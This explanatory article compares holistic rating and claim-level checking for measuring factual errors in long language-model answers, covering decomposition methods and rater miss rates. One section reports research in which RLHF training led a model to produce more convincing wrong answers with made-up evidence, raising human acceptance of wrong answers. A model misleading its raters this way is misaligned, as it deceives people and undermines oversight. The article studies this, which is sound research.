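# Checking long answers claim by claim or rating them as a whole: which finds more factual errors

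## Two ways to judge whether a long answer is true

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a question with paragraphs of fluent text, some of which may be false. Factuality evaluation measures how much of the text is false. Researchers use it to compare models, and developers can use the ratings in training. The two main methods are holistic rating, in which a rater reads the whole answer and gives it one judgement, and claim-level checking, in which someone splits the answer into short statements and judges each one separately.

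A short answer such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" makes one claim, so checking it claim by claim is much the same as rating it as a whole. A long answer makes many claims, and some can be true while others are false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that short biographies written by three chatbots of the time contained on average between 26 and 41 separate facts, and that about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not. A single label describes such a text poorly. If "true" means that every detail is correct, a biography with one wrong date gets the same label as one that is mostly invented. A middle label such as "partly true" doesn't help much, because raters have to decide for themselves how much error it covers, and they decide differently.

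### One judgement for the whole answer

A holistic rating can be a score, a preference between two answers, or a yes-or-no judgment on whether an answer contains a factual error. The rater may be a crowdworker, a trained freelancer, a subject expert, or an LLM judge (a language model prompted to do the same job).

The question raters are asked strongly affects what a holistic rating measures. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria seemed important to them. A separate group marked whether the same outputs contained each of ten kinds of error, including factual error. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. An overall quality score therefore partly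 reflects factual accuracy, along with everything else the rater noticed.

User preferences have the same problem. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where users put a question to two anonymous models with web search and voted for the better answer. They collected 12,652 votes but say they do not treat the winning answer as the correct one. Longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win. For a sample of about 800 conversations, the team had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Supporting citations were associated with more votes (a coefficient of 0.285 in the statistical model), but the association was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (0.273).

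Users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, were less easily impressed. They clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed, and length swayed them less than half as much. Both results are correlations, so it is hard to know whether the users or the questions explain the difference.

Holistic rating has been the usual choice. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on long summaries published between 2018 and 2022. Only 44 of them had people judge the long summaries. Raters judged the full summary at once in 37 of those papers and smaller pieces, such as sentences, in six. Holistic rating is appealing because it takes one pass and needs no extra tools, and a rater who sees the whole text can notice when true statements together give a misleading picture.

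### One verdict for each claim

Claim-level checking has three steps.

1. Splitting, or decomposition: someone turns the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information and can be true or false by themselves.
2. Checking: someone compares each claim with a knowledge source, which may be one document, Wikipedia or the open web, and marks the claim as supported or not supported.
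3. Combining: the verdicts go into one result, most often the share of claims that are supported. That share is the answer's factual precision.

As a formula:

factual precision = number of supported claims ÷ number of claims in the answer

People can do every step by hand, though software now often does all of them. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, a paper from February 2026, describes the automated version, in which one language model splits each sentence into claims, a search module fetches evidence snippets for each claim, a verifier labels the claim using those snippets, and a last step combines the labels.

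*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studies the long, cited research reports that models with web search can now write. It checks whole sentences, because splitting them further can introduce mistakes, and labels each one supported, inconclusive or contradictory. If any part of a sentence is inconclusive or contradictory, the whole sentence gets that label. A single label can therefore still cover a mix of supported and unsupported claims, as it does when a whole answer is rated.

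### A worked example

Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the one in Chemistry in 1912." The last date is wrong. Take the Nobel Prize website's page *Marie Curie* as the knowledge source, and claim-level checking might go like this:

| Claim | What the source gives | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | Warsaw | Supported |
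| Marie Curie was born in 1867. | 7 November 1867 | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. | Physics, 1903 | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. | Chemistry | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Chemistry prize in 1912. | 1911 | Not supported |

Four claims out of five are supported, so the factual precision is 80%, and the table shows exactly where the error sits.

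The 80% score depends partly on how the sentence is split into claims. The list above separates the Chemistry prize from its year but keeps the Physics prize and its year together. Separating both would give six claims and a score of 83%, while keeping both together would give four claims and a score of 75%, even though the sentence would still contain the same single mistake.

A rater could instead read the sentence once and judge it as a whole. On a scale of 1 to 5 it could easily get a 5, because it is fluent and specific, and most of it matches what an educated reader half remembers. A rater who noticed the wrong year might give it a 4 or a 2, depending on how much the error bothers them, and the score alone wouldn't show why. If asked whether the sentence contains a factual error, a rater should say yes, but only one who notices that "1912" is wrong will do so, and the answer would also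 be yes if all five claims were wrong. If raters had to choose between this sentence and "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes", which is shorter and entirely correct, they might well prefer the one with the wrong date for its detail.

Claim-level checking requires someone to look up the year of the Chemistry prize, whereas a rater who skims the whole sentence may never consider the year. The checker can still make a mistake by misreading the page or by accepting the claim because the rest was correct.

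### Supported, true and complete

"Supported" means only that the chosen knowledge source backs the claim, not that the claim is true. Curie had two daughters, Irène and Ève, but the Nobel page mentions only Irène, so a checker using that page alone would have to mark "Curie had two daughters" as not supported. A source can also be inconsistent. The same page gives Curie's birthplace as "Warsaw, Russian Empire (now Poland)" in one line and "Warsaw, Poland" in another, so a claim that she was born in the Russian Empire could pass or fail depending on which line the checker found.

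Min and colleagues define their score relative to a source that users consider trustworthy, and don't claim to measure truth in general. That seems reasonable for biographies checked against Wikipedia. It is less reasonable for research, where, as Huang and colleagues point out, a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. A claim can then match its citation and still contradict what most researchers in the field believe.

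Factual precision covers only the claims an answer makes, so it doesn't measure completeness. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" is one supported claim and scores 100%, but it is nearly useless as an answer to "Who was Marie Curie?" Factual recall measures how much of what a complete answer should contain is in the answer. To compute it, someone has to decide what a complete answer should contain, which is harder than checking a date. *From Refuse to Richness*, an August 2026 paper on training models to give fuller answers, criticizes several well-known claim-level methods for scoring only what a model wrote and ignoring what a rich answer needed.

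Counting small units of content began as a way to judge what a text included. In 2004 Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed the Pyramid method for grading summaries. Annotators compared several summaries that different people had written of the same material and identified content units, which are pieces of information about the size of a clause, however they are worded. Each unit's weight was the number of summaries that contained it. The method is named for the shape this produced, with a few units that every writer included at the top and many that only one writer included at the bottom. To grade a new summary, annotators added up the weights of its units and divided by the highest total possible with that many units. The score measured whether a summary included the content that people found important, but not whether the summary was true.

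In 2023, two teams used the same kind of unit to check whether text written by language models was true. Krishna and colleagues split model-written summaries into clauses, had raters judge each clause against the original document, and averaged the results. Min and colleagues did something similar for biographies, which had no original document, by checking claims against Wikipedia. Both teams compare their units to Nenkova and Passonneau's but, unlike them, give every claim the same weight, so a wrong year for a Nobel Prize lowers the score as much as a wrong middle name.

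### Agreement is not accuracy

With either method, researchers commonly assess their raters by measuring inter-rater agreement. They give the same text to several raters and see how closely their judgements match. Accuracy, or how often a rater's verdict is correct, matters more, but high agreement doesn't establish it.

If two raters check the five Curie claims and both accept the wrong year, 1912, they agree on all five claims, but each is 80% accurate and misses the one error. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of two witnesses to the same event who may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Disagreement shows that at least one rater is mistaken or the instructions are unclear, but agreement is weaker evidence that the raters are right.

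Raw agreement can also look better than it is. Say 95% of the claims in some set of answers are supported, and two raters hand out "supported" at random 95% of the time. They will match on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of claims without reading a word. Observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance. Statisticians therefore correct for chance with measures of the form

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

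which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. In this example it comes out at about −0.05. The correction is worth making, but the corrected figure is still about agreement. Hosking and colleagues got a chance-corrected 0.64 from their crowdworkers on factual errors and call that good. In a follow-up experiment, crowdworkers still reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found when they went through a sample carefully themselves.

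Measuring accuracy requires knowing the right verdicts in advance. One way to do this is to hide claims with known answers among the ordinary ones. Huang and colleagues took real sentences from research reports and planted errors in them, modelled on mistakes that models make. They mixed these with sentences they had confirmed as supported and added them all to the batches their experts were checking, where they made up a quarter of the items. This method measures accuracy, which agreement can't, but an unbalanced mix of claims can make a poor rater look accurate. Four in five of the known-answer claims were unsupported, so a rater who rejected everything would have been right about four in five of them.

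### When a missed error becomes a reward

A developer who only wanted to rank two models might accept a few missed errors, provided raters missed them equally often for both. Missed errors matter more when the ratings are used for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's ratings of whole answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If raters prefer a confident false answer to a plain true one, this training tends to make the false one more likely. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, give the example of a rater who prefers a fluent sentence naming Sydney as Australia's capital to the single word "Canberra".

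There is some evidence that this happens. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on predicted human ratings, then gave people three minutes to judge each of its answers to questions about long passages. People approved of more answers after the training, but correctness barely changed, and in one version of the experiment the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven small open models directly on preferences, and the rate of false answers rose in five and fell in two. This result deserves some caution, because an LLM judge decided what counted as false by giving each answer a single score from 0 to 10, which is itself a holistic rating.

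The proposed fix is to swap the labels whenever the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is true. This works for the Sydney and Canberra example, but it requires one true-or-false label for each answer, and a biography with thirty claims will rarely fit either label cleanly.

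## How many errors whole-answer raters miss

In the most direct measurement, from 2023, crowdworkers who read whole answers reported a factual error in about 4% of them, while the researchers carefully checked a sample and found errors in about 20%. On those figures, the crowdworkers missed roughly four in five faulty answers. The estimate is rough and varies a lot with the tone of the answer. In other experiments, readers missed from about 30% to over 70% of the errors or wrong answers, depending on the task and on how well someone had hidden the mistake.

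### From reading to a rating

A rater judging a whole answer reads it, forms an impression, perhaps looks something up, and gives a verdict. Raters miss different errors at each of these steps.

Raters mostly miss omissions and distortions of a source when they read an answer. They can't notice that it leaves something out or quotes a passage selectively unless they know the subject or also read the source. In the question-answering experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters had three minutes and a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than most people can read in that time. They had to rely on the quotations in the answer, some of which were fragments that seemed to support a wrong conclusion.

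A rater's overall impression of a response also affects how they judge its facts. In the first of their two studies, Hosking and colleagues included some pairs in which one response was the same model's answer to a different request, mainly to check that the crowdworkers were paying attention. The crowdworkers rated the misplaced response lower more than 97% of the time, but they also marked it as factually wrong more often. Answering a different request doesn't make a response less accurate, and the instructions told raters to judge the facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that raters decided the response was bad and then expected to find errors in it. The same habit would favour a response that sounds good, so whole-answer raters are most likely to miss false statements in confident, well-written text.

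Raters then do very little checking. The instructions asked them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the job paid 60 pence for a pair of responses and the median worker earned over £13 an hour. A typical worker therefore spent less than three minutes on two responses, while also looking for repetition, formatting mistakes and several other problems. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people checked single sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models, at a rate of about 25 sentences an hour. At that pace, a ten-sentence answer would take 24 minutes. Without that kind of time, raters miss plausible errors, such as a wrong year or an invented name, because these look right until somebody looks them up.

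Finally, a rater who has noticed an error has to decide how much to lower the rating for it. The first study by Hosking and colleagues covered 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models and the rest by people. Factual errors lowered ratings much less than refusals did. The researchers used a lasso regression, a statistical model that sets the weakest effects to zero, and six of the ten kinds of error kept some effect. The other four, which include harmful content, each appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts, so the result doesn't mean that raters are indifferent to them.

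The low weight for factual errors is harder to interpret than it looks. Raters may notice these errors and not care much, or the people giving overall scores may simply not notice what the separate group of error-checkers found. The marks for factual errors were also noisier. Agreement on them was 0.64, against 0.94 for refusals, and a regression tends to underestimate the effect of anything that raters record unreliably. One more result suggests that raters partly just forget about accuracy: people who had gone through the error checklist gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely. (Some of that is probably people staying consistent with their own marks.)

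Scores can also cluster near the top, which makes errors harder to detect from the scores. In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024), crowdworkers judging whether answers dealt properly with questions mostly gave 3s and 4s for both individual qualities and overall satisfaction. Either they weren't very critical or they couldn't see the flaws, and most said they knew little about the topics.

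### How tone changes what raters report

The regression relied on crowdworkers' own error marks, which could be wrong too. For their second study, Hosking and colleagues had five models produce 1,500 answers under hidden instructions. Some instructions asked for a cautious, uncertain tone, some for an authoritative, persuasive one, and some for very simple or very complex language. One set had no instruction about style. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored overall quality, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex each answer sounded. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

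They published both sets of rates, and the share of faulty answers that the crowdworkers missed follows from them:

share missed = 1 − (crowdworkers' rate ÷ researchers' rate)

| Style of answer | Factual error, according to crowdworkers | Factual error, according to the researchers | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |
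| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 80% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 76% |

The researchers found a factual error in almost one in four assertive answers, while crowdworkers reported one in only one in 45. Crowdworkers also thought the assertive answers were the most accurate of the first three styles and the cautious answers the least accurate, but the researchers found the opposite. When comparing two models, this is worse than missing errors at the same high rate in both, because the more assertive model would look more accurate while being less so.

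Part of the difference arises because the cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. The cautious instruction also raised the rate of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the table leaves refusals out. Neither point explains why crowdworkers reported more errors in the cautious answers than in the plain ones.

Assertive answers also got better overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68 (1 is a perfect match). A good answer may seem more assertive simply because it's good, so it's hard to tell whether assertiveness raised the scores.

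### How solid the estimate is

The experts in this study were the researchers themselves, who knew what they expected to find. They describe their marks as a useful but not strictly unbiased estimate, and they may have been too strict. Still, the share missed for plain answers would fall to half only if they were wrong about more than half of the answers they reported as faulty, which seems unlikely.

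If the researchers' verdicts are right and both groups judged comparable answers, the difference between the two rates in the table is the minimum share of answers that contained an error and that the crowd did not flag. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain a factual error and the crowd flags 4. If those 4 are all among the 20, the crowd has missed 16 of the 20 faulty answers, or 80%. If all 4 are accurate, it has missed all 20. The table also counts answers rather than individual errors, so an answer with five false statements counts once, and a rater who spots one of the five gets full credit.

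However, individual raters may have noticed more errors than the 4.3% figure reflects, because the researchers combined verdicts by vote. In the first study they collected four judgements of each text and kept the most common verdict, and they used a similar set-up for the second. If only one rater in four spots a wrong date, the result is "no error".

The sample is also small. Its 300 examples are spread over five styles, which leaves about 60 for each, and fewer after refusals are removed. The published percentages are consistent with 12 faulty answers in 59 for the plain style, 6 in 48 for the cautious one and 14 in 57 for the assertive one. The 95% confidence interval for the true error rate of plain answers is about 12% to 32%, which puts the share missed between 64% and 87%. The same calculation gives 86% to 94% for assertive answers and zero to 71% for cautious ones, so the 43% in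 the table for cautious answers is very imprecise.

### Errors that somebody planted

Planting an error avoids most disputes about who is right, because someone knows where the error is. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked labelers at OpenAI to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Other labelers then listed everything they could find wrong with each summary and rated it from 1 to 7. Their whole job was to find faults, and they had the source text and no time limit. However, the instructions told them to read only as much of the source as they needed.

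Labelers without help found the planted flaw 27% of the time. Those who could also see eight criticisms written by a language model found it 45% of the time, still less than half. Ordinary errors should be easier to find because nobody is trying to hide them, but ordinary raters have less time and are told less clearly to look for faults.

The experiment also included ordinary summaries written by a model. Labelers working alone criticized 54% of them and gave an average rating of 5.6. Labelers who saw the model's criticisms criticized 78% and gave an average of 4.9. Both groups rated the same summaries, so the lower score came from what the labelers noticed or were shown. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid with assistance and 73% without, which suggests that assistance did not lead people to make many more bogus complaints. But most of the extra criticisms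 concerned missing content, and criticisms of inaccuracies rose only modestly, so these figures are only partly about factual error.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted errors that were much easier to see. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 everyday questions, some with factual errors, and edited the results by hand. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. 377 crowdworkers compared the versions in pairs, and Wu and Aji converted the workers' choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Correct answers of about 100 words scored 1091, and answers of the same length with about three major errors scored 1025. Under the Elo formula, that gap means the correct answer should win about 59% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Correct answers of 50 words scored 970, below the long ones with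 major errors.

Twenty annotators with master's degrees did much better on a sample of 200 pairs. Their judgements gave the long correct answers a rating of 1162 and the long answers with major errors 892, which corresponds to the correct answer winning about 83% of the time. They also rated the short correct answers above the long wrong ones. Because these were preferences, a low figure can mean that raters missed the errors or that they saw them and liked the answer anyway. Asking about accuracy separately from helpfulness and language should help to tell these apart. Doing so improved GPT-4's judgements but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers'.

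### Wrong answers that readers accepted

Planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make by themselves. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) examined 517 of ChatGPT's actual answers to programming questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, and found incorrect information in 52%. They then showed twelve programmers ChatGPT's answers beside human ones, without saying which was which, and gave them 20 minutes to work through up to eight questions. The programmers could run code and search most of the web, but they failed to recognize wrong answers 39% of the time.

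Programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of cases, and 77% of those preferred answers were wrong. The 77% partly reflects the choice of questions, since ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight. Programmers who ignored accuracy would have picked a wrong answer about 63% of the time when they chose ChatGPT, and we would expect a lower rate from programmers who were successfully avoiding errors.

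When asked why they had accepted wrong answers, seven of the twelve programmers mentioned the thorough, logical explanations, and six mentioned their own lack of expertise. Their self-reported familiarity with a topic had no significant relationship with whether they overlooked an error, though with twelve people only a large effect would have been detectable. Time probably mattered more, since the programmers spent about four minutes on each question and its two answers, while Kabir and colleagues needed 216 person-hours to label their 517 answers, or about 25 minutes each.

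Training a model on people's ratings can make its wrong answers harder to catch. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters approved 41.0% of wrong answers before such training and 65.1% after it. The training ratings came from people judging the same kind of task. When the training instead used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, approval of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For short programs, which raters had ten minutes to test, approval of incorrect ones rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

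The question-answering task had only two possible answers, so a rater guessing at random would approve half of the wrong ones. Raters did slightly better than that before the model's training and clearly worse afterwards. Depending on the experiment, between 71% and 90% of raters made more mistakes after the training. Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because on the question-answering task raters used their full three minutes in both conditions and earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one. The cause seems to be that wrong answers had become more consistent, with more convincing made-up evidence, and wrong programs had become harder to read.

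A high miss rate for whole answers doesn't prove that splitting the text would have helped. None of the experiments above had people judge the same answers claim by claim, though Krishna and colleagues did this with summaries. Wen and colleagues say that finer-grained feedback still needs testing.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 comparison with a language model released in 2025 or 2026. A few recent studies are similar, but each measures something slightly different.

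Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, took pairs of long factual answers by GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, and added errors to one answer in each pair by hand. Three non-expert annotators picked the better answer in about 63% of judgements, picked the one with the added errors in about 19%, and called a tie in 18%. Excluding ties, they were right 76.8% of the time. GPT-4o, used as a judge with a simple instruction to pick the better answer, was also right 63% of the time. This rose to 78% with longer instructions that had it write its own answer first.

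*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports a recheck of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled as consistent with their source. A language model flagged possible errors, and human annotators decided which were real. They found factual inconsistencies in 128 summaries, about 26%. This shows how often errors can remain in text that has passed a human check, but it isn't a miss rate because it leaves out the errors that the first annotators caught.

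The 475 people in the Gemini experiment judged 75.1% of sentences correctly on average, so people who check one sentence at a time also make many mistakes. Jain and colleagues used sentences because it was easier to establish reliably whether a sentence was correct than whether a whole response was. The difficulty of establishing this for whole responses may also explain why nobody has a current figure for whole-answer raters.

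Newer models probably make fewer errors in a typical answer, but that doesn't mean raters catch a larger share of those that remain. Saunders and colleagues found that flaws in summaries from more capable models were harder to criticize, and raters who rarely see errors have less reason to look for them. The share of errors missed may well have risen since 2023, but that's a guess.

### What a whole-answer rating catches

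Accuracy is only one of the things people want from an answer, and claim-level checking doesn't measure some of the others. A refusal contains no false claims about the subject, yet raters mark it down heavily. Claim-level checking can also miss a misunderstanding of the question. Kabir and colleagues found more conceptual errors than factual ones in ChatGPT's answers. Asked about the difference between three settings in Java, ChatGPT defined several related terms but never explained the difference. A checker could mark every definition as supported, while a person reading the whole reply with the question in mind would see at once that it was useless.

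Whole-answer ratings can also be right on average when individual verdicts are poor. In Wu and Aji's experiment, crowdworkers' Elo ratings of the 100-word answers fell as the errors got worse, from 1091 with no errors to 1074 with one minor error, 1032 with several minor ones and 1025 with several major ones. Despite the wrong answers they accepted, the twelve programmers gave human answers an average of 4.41 out of 5 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.21. A large number of careless ratings may be enough to show which of two models is more accurate if their answers are similar in length and tone, but models often differ in both.

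Better raters help. Hosking and colleagues suggest selecting raters, training them and rewarding accuracy, or carefully combining several raters' judgements. The annotators with master's degrees provide some evidence that selection helps. The evidence for rewarding accuracy is weaker, because Wen and colleagues' raters missed many wrong answers despite the bonus.

With several raters, a lot depends on how the researchers combine the verdicts. Taking a majority vote raised accuracy in the Gemini experiment from 75.1% to 80.6%. Voting works there because most raters were right about most sentences. It does harm when most raters miss the error. Suppose each rater has a 30% chance of noticing a particular mistake, roughly what the OpenAI labelers managed unaided, and that three raters work independently. The chance that at least two of them notice it is

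3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 22%

so a majority vote would do worse than a single rater. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Researchers who want to find errors would do better to follow up every complaint, even a lone one, and accept that some of the complaints will be mistaken.

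## How an answer is split into claims

Claim-level checking starts by splitting a text into a list of claims, which a language model now usually writes. The model processes one sentence at a time, often with some of the surrounding text, following an instruction and a few worked examples. In 2023, Min and colleagues had people correct each list that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, wrote, but fully automated methods skip this step.

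Mistakes in the list of claims carry over into the score. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, illustrate this with the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was English, but a faithful list must include "Babbage was French" because that claim is in the sentence. If the splitter leaves it out, nobody checks it and the score goes up. If the splitter adds "Babbage was a dancer", the score goes down because of a claim the model never wrote.

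### How small a claim should be

The Curie sentence from the worked example scored between 75% and 83%, depending on the split. Larger units can bring the score down to 0%:

| Unit | Claims | Supported | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Clauses: her birth, the Physics prize, the Chemistry prize | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Birthplace and birth year separated, each prize kept with its year | 4 | 3 | 75% |
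| The same, but with the Chemistry prize separated from its year | 5 | 4 | 80% |

Whole sentences are the easiest unit because they need no rewriting. Min and colleagues decided against them because ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 facts on average, so one label for a sentence, like one label for a whole answer, can cover both true and false facts. But smaller claims require more checks, which *ElementCheck* (2026) describes as a problem for long answers.

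It's hard to say where splitting should stop. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a claim that California and New York banned plastic bags. It divides naturally into one claim per state, but it could be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Trivial claims like these inflate the score. Adding "Warsaw is a place", "1867 is a year" and "physics is a science" to the five Curie claims would raise the score from 80% to 88%, even though the year would still be wrong. Metropolitansky and Larson don't treat smaller claims as better, partly for this reason and partly because earlier tests had not shown that finer splitting consistently improves checking.

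Wanner and colleagues do. They took a definition from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, for whom an atomic fact was a property of one individual or a relation between individuals, and split 21 example sentences by hand as finely as the definition allowed. (They don't treat existence as a property, which rules out "California exists".) A language model then imitated the examples. The researchers ran this splitter and several others on the same biographies, 500 from each of 12 language models, and computed Min and colleagues' score, FActScore, each time. Four of the splitters show the range:

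| Splitter | Claims per biography | Claims that the original sentence supports | Average score | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Alpaca 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% | 54.8% | 51.4% | 42.8% |
| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% | 55.9% | 52.2% | 46.9% |
| Prompt with the Russell-style examples | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% | 51.1% | 48.2% | 44.0% |
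| Grammar parser | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% | 36.8% | 36.5% |

The finest splitter produced more than twice as many claims as the coarsest, but the average score was the same. However, finer splitting lowered GPT-4's score and raised that of Alpaca 13B, a much weaker model, from 35.1% to 38.9%, which narrowed the gap between them from about 20 points to 12.

Badly formed claims distorted the scores more. The grammar parser picked out fragments of each sentence, and a language model rewrote them as full sentences, such as "Rights are civil", from a mention of civil rights, and "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", from a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's two degrees. GPT-4 scored below both ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B with this splitter, but above both with every other splitter in the study.

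Wanner and colleagues recommend deleting any claim that the original sentence doesn't support before checking the rest. This raised the average score with FActScore's own prompt from 35.3% to 38.0%. Fewer than 3% of the claims were unsupported, and removing 3% of the claims from every biography would add about one point at most, so some of the rise must have another cause. The most likely cause is that the data still included refusals, such as apologies for having no information about a person.

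### Choosing what to check

Biographies consist almost entirely of checkable facts, but most other answers mix facts with advice, opinions and figures of speech. If a splitter turns everything into claims, the checker has to mark the opinions as unsupported because there is no source for them. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE, a method published the same year by Wei and colleagues, extracted claims such as "I am 1000% better", which can't be checked, and "3.2 is a number", which is too obvious to need checking.

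VeriScore, a method from Song and colleagues, extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim describes a single event, such as a company's founding, or a single state, such as a town's location, with any details of time and place needed to identify it. When they applied it to text by GPT-4, it extracted about two claims per sentence from biographies, 1.7 from answers to everyday questions and only 0.03 from short stories.

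Three annotators compared lists of claims from SAFE and VeriScore and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. The test's design weakens this result, because annotators had to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce. The researchers also ran SAFE without its last step, a filter for irrelevant claims, to save time and money.

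A strict filter also discards factual claims. Metropolitansky and Larson tested several splitters on 396 answers by Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, after three annotators had marked which sentences contained a factual claim. The annotators had trouble agreeing, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final one. VeriScore extracted nothing from about a third of the sentences that contained a factual claim. SAFE missed almost none of them, but it extracted claims from over 93% of the sentences that contained no factual claim.

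A splitter can also leave out specific facts from a sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson give a hypothetical example in which "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" is split into the claims that the flag is iconic and that it has numerous stars and stripes. The first claim is an opinion and the second omits both numbers, so if the sentence had said 52 stars, the checker would have missed the error.

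### Making a claim stand alone

Whoever checks a claim often sees only that claim, so it has to make sense on its own. FActScore's splitter produced "His notable film credits include *The Game*" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, and a search for that sentence can't establish who "his" refers to. VeriScore avoids this by giving the language model the user's question, up to three sentences before the one it is splitting, and one sentence after it.

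Sometimes the surrounding text doesn't settle the meaning either. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies benefited in both areas or in one area each. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's method, has the language model judge whether a group of readers would probably agree on one meaning. If not, it discards the whole sentence, even if part of it was clear. This keeps the splitter from guessing at a claim, but an answer's vaguest sentences can go unchecked. When Claimify fills a gap, it puts the added words in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", because inferred words are less reliable than words from the text.

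A claim can look complete but lack a qualifier it needs. Suppose an answer reports that John Smith argued for government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. If the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker who finds that Smith opposes regulating AI may mark it as false, because the claim doesn't mention electric vehicles.

Names can be ambiguous too. In an example from *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024), a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson claims that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" isn't enough, because evidence about another Ann Jansson could make the claim look true.

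Gunjal and Durrett's solution is the molecular fact, a claim with just enough context to pick out the right person, place or event. Among all the rewritings that make a claim unambiguous, the best is the one that the most documents fully support:

best rewriting = the *m* for which |E(*m*)| is largest

Here *m* is a rewriting and |E(*m*)| is the number of documents that support every part of it. "Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer" does well by this rule. A version that added her birth date and club would do worse, because many pages about her won't mention them.

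Nobody can count all those documents, so GPT-4 Turbo approximates the rule. It judges from memory whether several people share the name and, if so, adds a distinguishing detail to the claim, such as a profession or birth year. Metropolitansky and Larson object that when the text doesn't settle who is meant, relying on the model's memory can introduce new errors.

Gunjal and Durrett tested the method on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. An automatic checker compared each claim with the Wikipedia pages of everyone who had that name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and was based on the right person's page.

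| Version of the claim | Average length | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts on unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic claim, no added context | 7.6 words | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| SAFE's rewriting | 9.9 words | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| Molecular fact | 15.0 words | 74.7% | 38.8% |
| Simple prompt to add context | 15.6 words | 76.2% | 33.6% |

Every way of adding context helped, and the simple prompt did best overall. Molecular facts did best on unsupported claims, but there were only about 116 of these, judging by the percentages, so the lead over the simple prompt was about six claims. Even with molecular facts, the checker accepted more than 60% of the claims it should have rejected.

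### Adding too much

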